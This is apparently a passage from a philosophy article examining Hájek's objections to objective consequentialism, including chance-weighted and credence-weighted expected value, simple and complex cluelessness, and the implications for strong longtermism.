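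An older dispute concerns the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if they can do it. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that objective consequentialism conflicts with this principle.

1. According to objective consequentialism, you ought always to produce the best consequences.
2. In some situations you cannot produce them.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
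4. So objective consequentialism is false.

Howard-Snyder defends line 2 by analogy with a game of chess against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion. She can make each of the moves in some series that would beat him, but she cannot beat him, because she doesn't know which series it is. In her view, you can do something, in the sense that matters for obligation, only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that you do it.

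Andrić accepts that the player cannot beat Karpov, but rejects line 1. The definition of objective consequentialism states what makes an act obligatory, and is not itself an instruction to produce the best consequences. If beating Karpov would have the best consequences, the player's only duty is to make the particular moves that would beat him, starting with a certain pawn move, and she can make those moves. The theory assesses only acts that people can perform, so it never requires an impossible act.

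This is a good defence for chess, because somebody could whisper the winning moves to the player and she could make them. Clumsiness is different, because not even God could whisper instructions that would get you to the pub at 17 milliseconds past instead of 18. If the theory assesses only acts that people can perform, it has to ignore exact arrivals and assess loosely described acts, which on Hájek's view have no definite long-run consequences. Objective consequentialism can therefore respect "ought" implies "can" and still fail to determine which of your options is right. Andrić thinks the theory ultimately fails anyway, because we don't know which act is right.

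One might argue that you can arrive at an exact time because you might do so by luck. J. L. Austin thought that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt was able to sink it, in the ordinary sense of "able". Howard-Snyder denies that success is enough. Carlson suggested a looser condition than hers, which requires only that you would succeed if you tried to perform the act under some description. Arriving at 17 milliseconds past meets this condition because it is also entering the pub, and you would succeed if you tried to enter. Arriving at 18 milliseconds past meets it for the same reason. In this looser sense you can do either, but you still can't choose which.

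### Acting wrongly whatever you do

Other critics accept that unperformed acts have definite consequences and argue that the theory then condemns too much. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, holds that people almost always have an alternative with better consequences than the act they choose, so the theory implies that nearly everything anyone does is wrong. In Crocker's example, he met his class on time instead of typing the winning number into an online lottery and giving the prize to charity, though nothing would have stopped him from pressing those keys.

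Clumsiness weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. If only options count, arriving at an exact moment is no longer one of the better things you could have done. Entering a different lottery number still is, because anyone who can type can choose the digits. Hájek's objection is more radical, since he thinks that for most choices objective consequentialism implies neither that you acted rightly nor that you acted wrongly.

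Gustafsson describes a choice in which you cannot comply with the theory whatever you do. You will become either an investment banker or a voluntary worker. You are selfish, so you will become a banker, grow rich and do little good with the money. That outcome has a value of 1. If you had become a voluntary worker, you would have been less selfish to begin with, and the outcome would have had a value of 2. So becoming a banker is wrong. But if you were that less selfish person and became a banker, you would do a great deal of good with your money, and the outcome would have a value of 3. So if you became a voluntary worker, that would be wrong too.

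The example assumes that each act has exactly one closest world. Hájek denies this, but Gustafsson believes that a version with probabilities could avoid the assumption. Describing the acts more finely doesn't solve the problem, just as it doesn't in Hájek's dilemma. We could divide becoming a banker into a selfish and an altruistic version, and the altruistic version would not be wrong, but you cannot perform it in your actual situation.

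### Deontology, virtue ethics and staying at home

Hájek thinks that clumsiness affects any moral theory that gives weight to long-run consequences. Deontology, which is based on duties and rules, usually does. For example, a duty to keep a promise may give way if keeping it would be disastrous. Consequences also matter in virtue ethics, which is centred on good character, since a charitable person cares whether help does any good. Hájek quotes John Rawls, who said that a doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy", and Rosalind Hursthouse, who describes a surgeon unsure whether an operation will benefit or harm the patient.

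These remarks show that other theories count consequences, but not that they count remote ones. Hursthouse's surgeon worries about the patient, not about who will be born in five hundred years. Wiblin raised a further advantage for deontologists in the 80,000 Hours interview: a person who wants to avoid stealing can choose a course of action that includes no theft, and doesn't need millisecond control to follow it. Hájek agrees that deontology and virtue ethics depend less on exactly what the consequences would be. The danger is greatest for a theory that lets very bad consequences override a duty no matter how distant those consequences are, because the possible futures differ so much in value.

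Some deontologists may even have a reason to do nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen start from the common assumptions that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it and stronger than reasons to benefit people. A drive to the supermarket affects traffic and conceptions, and over the centuries it will cause many deaths and prevent many others. You have no more reason to expect the benefits to predominate than the harms. Since the assumptions give more weight to the harms you cause, they imply that you should do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting motionless at home. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

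Staying at home would not avoid clumsiness. As Hájek says in the interview, there are many exact ways to shut yourself in, and they too have unforeseen consequences. If you sat still until you died, people would have to come for your body, which would also have consequences. MacAskill and Mogensen recognise that one particular history would follow from your sitting still, but suggest that you might merely allow each event in it to happen, rather than make it happen. That difference matters to many deontologists, but it doesn't give you any more control over which history follows.

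## Replacing counterfactuals with probabilities, and what this means for longtermism

Hájek suggests three ways consequentialists could revise their view. They could count only short-term and unspecific consequences, weigh possible consequences by their chances, or weigh them by degrees of belief. He thinks the short-term version still fails and both probabilistic versions are more promising.

### Counting only short-term consequences

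If you helped the old lady across the street, she would be happier for the next few minutes. If you went to the pub, you would have fun for an hour or two. Most people accept such counterfactuals as common sense. It is much harder to believe that one exact sequence of neurons would fire in your brain at the pub, or that you would later have two children, five grandchildren and eleven great-grandchildren. Cluelessness and clumsiness are also less serious problems for someone who counts only the vague, early consequences, since almost any way of entering the pub leads to a pleasant evening. Lenman similarly thought that agents should attend to visible consequences, so far as they attend to consequences at all.

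Hájek objects that this version still fails on the psychopath's doomsday device, which kills billions of people if a fair coin lands heads. The deaths would be immediate, and it doesn't matter exactly how the world ends. But whether those people die still depends on the toss, so considering only the next minute doesn't help.

On this theory, the certain exposure to risk can still count as bad. That is enough to make connecting the device wrong when the alternative is to leave it alone, but it understates how bad the act is, which matters when the alternative is also bad. Suppose that each death counts as −1 and each exposure to the risk as −0.0001. For eight billion people, the total for exposure is −800,000. Connecting the device would then rank above an act that was certain to kill a million people, even though the device has a 50% chance of killing all eight billion. A consequentialist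 could avoid this result by treating a 50% risk of death as half as bad as death, but that means weighing outcomes by their chances, which is what Hájek proposes.

### Weighing outcomes by their chances

On the chance-based version, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ ch(O | A) × v(O).

The sum runs over all possible outcomes O, where v(O) is the value of an outcome and ch(O | A) is its conditional chance given the act, at the time of the choice. The right act is the one with the highest V(A). Pruss (2008) had also suggested that consequentialists who give up the counterfactuals could use expected values instead.

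If each death counts as −1, connecting the device has a value of ½ × (−8 billion) + ½ × 0, or −4 billion. Leaving it alone has a value of 0. If the device went off only when one particular ticket won a million-ticket lottery, connecting it would have a value of −8,000, which is still terrible. The psychopath's beliefs don't affect these values, so connecting the device has a value of −4 billion even if he is convinced that the coin will land tails.

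The formula also avoids the problem of unperformed acts. If you never go to the pub, your trip has no consequences, but the chance of a fair coin landing heads given that you went is still one half. Hájek regards such conditional chances as features of the actual world. He thinks they can exist even if a free act, such as going to the pub, has no chance of its own.

Chances are also more stable than outcomes. How a coin lands depends on the exact flick of the thumb, but the chance of heads is one half no matter who tosses it or how high. Hájek's other illustration is the Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs where a ball released at the top bounces left or right at each peg and lands in one of the bins below. Nobody can predict the path of a single ball, but many balls will form a bell-shaped heap directly under the point of release. If you move that point to the left, the heap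 moves left too.

Suppose the board has a thousand rows, and you move the release point one bin to the left. If you drop one ball from the old point and one from the new, the ball from the new point will finish further left only about 51% of the time. So you are almost clueless about how the two balls will compare, even though you are certain that the average resting place has moved by exactly one bin.

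To choose between two acts, you need to know only which has the higher expected value, not what either value is. Hájek thinks we can often know this. Drivers who wait until after rush hour can be confident that they have shortened their expected journey, without knowing how long it will take. Similarly, he says, we can be almost certain that donating to Oxfam has a higher expected value than going on a killing spree. As for clumsiness, entering the pub a millisecond later makes almost no difference to the chance that a future Hitler is born, and is even less likely to change which of two acts has the higher expected value.

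The comparison works well when an act shifts the whole range of outcomes in one direction. On the board, no peg can turn a shift to the left into a shift to the right, but in history, later events might reverse the direction of an act's effects. Hájek also says that he needs only comparisons between chances, not their numerical values. Such comparisons aren't enough if an act raises both the chance of a wonderful future and the chance of a terrible one, because the verdict then depends on how much it raises each.

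### Small changes in chance and very large stakes

In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller argues more fully that routine acts barely alter the chances of broad features of the far future, such as whether there is a genocide. Imagine two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. You toss one of them. If it lands the way it is biased, you toss it again, and if not, you switch to the other coin. After a hundred tosses, the last result matches the bias of the first coin slightly less than 51% of the time, so the choice of the first coin has almost no effect on the chances of the last result.

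In the same way, Shiller argues, each act leaves open an enormous number of futures, and which ones it leaves open has almost nothing to do with how good they are, so they resemble a random sample of all the futures that were possible before. Large random samples from one population resemble each other, so helping the old lady and going to the pub leave open nearly the same mixture of good and bad futures. To show how large the samples are, a deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and Shiller roughly estimates that the future could have about 10³¹ different total values. If each order of one shuffled deck led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ futures for every total value. He allows that some special acts have lasting effects on the chances of good and bad futures.

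But a small change in probability can change expected value a lot. Suppose a trip to the pub changes the chance of a flourishing future by one in a trillion, and that this future would contain 10¹⁵ more happy lives. The trip then changes the expected number of happy lives by 1,000, which matters far more than one old lady's safe crossing. Nobody knows whether the trip raises the chance or lowers it. So even if Shiller is right, we may be as clueless about objective expected values as we were about outcomes.

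Clumsiness is easier to deal with, because the expected value of going to the pub already averages over all the ways you might arrive. Two exact arrival times may differ slightly in expected value, but you don't have to choose between them.

### Which chances count

Shiller's argument requires chances in the fundamental laws of nature, so it gives no support if determinism is true. Hájek takes a broader view of chance, pointing out that statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and large numbers of particles, also uses probabilities that seem objective. Whether determinism leaves room for such chances is controversial. *Chance, determinism, and unsettledness* (Eagle 2019) sets out an argument that it does not, because chancy outcomes must be unsettled and determinism settles every outcome in advance.

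Even if these chances exist, they depend on how much of the world we describe exactly. If we specify only your movements to the millisecond, the rest of the world can still vary, and so can the outcome. But if we specify the state of the whole world, deterministic laws allow only one future, and every chance is 0 or 1. The act's expected value is then the value of that future, which again depends on tiny details. So under determinism Hájek needs chances that apply to loosely described situations, like the chances in genetics or weather forecasting.

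Wroński (2020), in *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances*, argues that chances of both kinds can exist at once and lead to opposite verdicts. His example is a gambler who has promised his winnings to charity and can either stop or take one last throw of two dice. Stopping has a value of 1. If he throws two ones, the winnings double, which has a value of 1.5. If he throws anything else, the charity gets nothing. The ordinary chance of two ones is 1 in 36, so throwing has an expected value of about 0.04, and the gambler should stop. But a machine throws the dice, and its exact state already guarantees two ones. The chance that takes this state into account is 1, so throwing has an expected value of 1.5, and he should throw.

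Wroński favours the ordinary chance, on the grounds that we blame a killer for pulling the trigger, not for arranging particles in the exact way that led to the death. He admits that a consequentialist who appeals to blame cares about something besides maximising value. Hájek could instead argue that people choose between loosely described acts, so the relevant chances are conditional on those acts. This helps in the pub case but not in the gambler case, because the state of the machine does not depend on exactly how the gambler presses the button.

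### Whether the theory is still objective

On the chance-based version, an act can be wrong even if it turns out well. If the psychopath connects the device and the coin lands tails, nobody dies, but he has still acted wrongly. Anyone who thought that rightness depends on actual outcomes will see this as a different theory. It is objective only in that rightness doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

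J.-P. Vessel had already defended a view of this kind in 2007. He argued that consequentialism needs probabilities even if the world is deterministic, and not because of limits on what people can know. Sometimes neither of two incompatible counterfactuals with the same antecedent is true, as with the demon's coin, so the theory needs an objective probability for each. Most consequentialists had assumed that it needed probabilities only if the world was chancy. The chance-based version is therefore a recognised form of objective consequentialism, but it drops the idea that the best act is the one that would lead to the best history.

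### Weighing outcomes by degrees of belief

Subjective consequentialism uses the same formula with credences in place of chances:

V(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × v(O).

Here Cr(O | A) is the agent's credence in an outcome given the act. Clumsiness is even less of a problem for this version, because a rational person would need extraordinary evidence to expect a better future from acting at one millisecond rather than the next. But if any consistent credences were acceptable, the psychopath who was certain of tails would do nothing wrong. Hájek therefore thinks the relevant credences should fit the evidence.

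One such requirement is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Hájek gives in a simplified form:

Cr(X | ch(X) = p) = p.

If you know only that the chance of rain is 30%, you should be 30% confident that it will rain. If you are unsure of the chance, you should average the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose you think the coin attached to the device is equally likely to be fair or to have a 90% chance of heads. Your credence in heads should be 70%, and given that credence, connecting the device has an expected value of −5.6 billion.

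Hájek uses the principle to apply knowledge of chances to subjective consequentialism. He says that if you are almost certain that donating to Oxfam has a higher objective expected value than connecting the device, your subjective expected values should rank them in the same order. This does not always follow. Suppose you are 99% sure that one act is better than another by 1 unit, but think there is a 1% chance that it is worse by 1,000. Its expected value by your own credences is about 9 units lower, even though you are almost certain that it is better. One would expect such lopsided stakes when the far future is involved.

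### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hájek quotes Greaves as writing that we can never have "even the faintest idea" which of two acts has the higher subjective expected value. He asks how this could be so, since people can calculate it from their own credences and values. But Greaves states the claim only as a worry, and then argues that it is mistaken in cases like that of the old lady.

For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves says you should have equal credence in both. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out in expected value, even though the actual effects almost certainly would not. Helping therefore has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable benefit to her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

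The argument relies on a Principle of Indifference, on which we should give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and be 50% confident that it is red, or you could list ten colours and be 10% confident. Greaves concedes this, but says that medical statistics and everyday reasoning both depend on some restricted version. Hájek doubts that the principle applies even to helping the old lady. If it doesn't, he needs another reason to treat the unknown effects as balanced.

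In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect each act to have better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, both directly and through how many children families choose to have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetric, so indifference does not apply.

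Greaves suggests that a rational person in this position might have imprecise credences, which philosophers represent with a set of probability functions instead of one. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this idea to a choice between the bednet charity, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. He combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. He concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bednets.

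*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the values below for the choice. In this case, the future goes badly if people use up the world's resources.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 30% if you pay for the wish, and anywhere from 20% to 80% if you pay for bednets. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then the bednets could never be better for the future, which is not the case they intend.) The wish has an expected value of 6. The bednets have an expected value of 30 if the probability is 20% and −60 if it is 80%, so neither donation is better across the whole range.

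Hájek would call this indeterminacy rather than cluelessness. If your credences don't rank the donations, there is no hidden fact about which is better from your point of view. Greaves finds it most promising to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible, because this explains why such choices are so uncomfortable. Hájek's label fits less well if the right credences are the ones the evidence supports, because there may then be a correct answer that we don't know. He accepts that this would be another kind of cluelessness.

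He accepts indeterminacy in hard cases because easy ones, such as choosing between donating to Oxfam and going on a killing spree, still have answers. But those answers don't help anyone choose between two good charities, and the Oxfam case may not be easy. If nobody can weigh the long-run effects of saving children, it is not obvious why the long-run effects of killing people should be any clearer. Sufficiently imprecise credences could leave even Oxfam and the killing spree unranked, which is the result Hájek called absurd when it came from indeterminate counterfactuals.

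### Longtermism

Hájek's argument affects some versions of longtermism more than others. On the "ex post" version Mogensen describes, the differences in value between the outcomes we can bring about depend overwhelmingly on events across the long run. This version compares whole histories, including those that would have followed acts nobody performed, so the differences in value it relies on don't exist if there are no such histories.

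According to Kollin and colleagues, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill instead defend "axiological strong longtermism", the view that how good our options are depends more on their effects in the far future than on anything else. Their "deontic strong longtermism" makes the same claim about what we ought to do. The main argument for both views appeals to expected value. The future could be so vast that even a tiny increase in the probability of a good one outweighs any benefit in the near term. Hájek's attack on counterfactuals doesn't undermine this argument, because it doesn't require a fact about what would have happened.

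It does require probabilities and expected values for the far future. Hayden Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers the possibility that the value of humanity's future resembles a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. The expected value of the future would then be undefined, even though the curve has a clear middle.

Imprecision is the more widely discussed threat. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible amount of it would undermine their case. They think, for example, that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce the risks of AI saves as little as one life per $100,000. They are less sure of this than of the same claim about a single precise credence. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Even if we know that human extinction would be bad, we may not know which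 acts make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of, and we have no principled way to assign them a probability.

These examples show that well-meant efforts can backfire, but not that backfiring is likely enough to reverse the ranking. Hájek's argument about counterfactuals does not settle how wide the range of reasonable credences should be, which remains a matter of judgment.

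If the range is wide, strong longtermism may give no guidance. Kollin and colleagues propose that we then "bracket" the effects we are clueless about. One of their rules sets aside every beneficiary for whom we cannot tell which act is better. The rule they prefer uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom we can tell. In the example with the two charities, both rules set aside the future and recommend the bednets, by 10 to 1. Since we are usually more clueless about distant effects than near ones, Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term.

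Bracketing has its own problems. It can rank three acts in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first. Someone who followed such a ranking might make a series of trades that leaves them with less than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this with an extra rule for sequences of choices. They also have to say who the future beneficiaries are when different acts lead to different people, and suggest counting regions of space and time instead of people. A longtermist can still object that bracketing ignores what may be by far the largest effects of an act just because we cannot tell whether they are good or bad.
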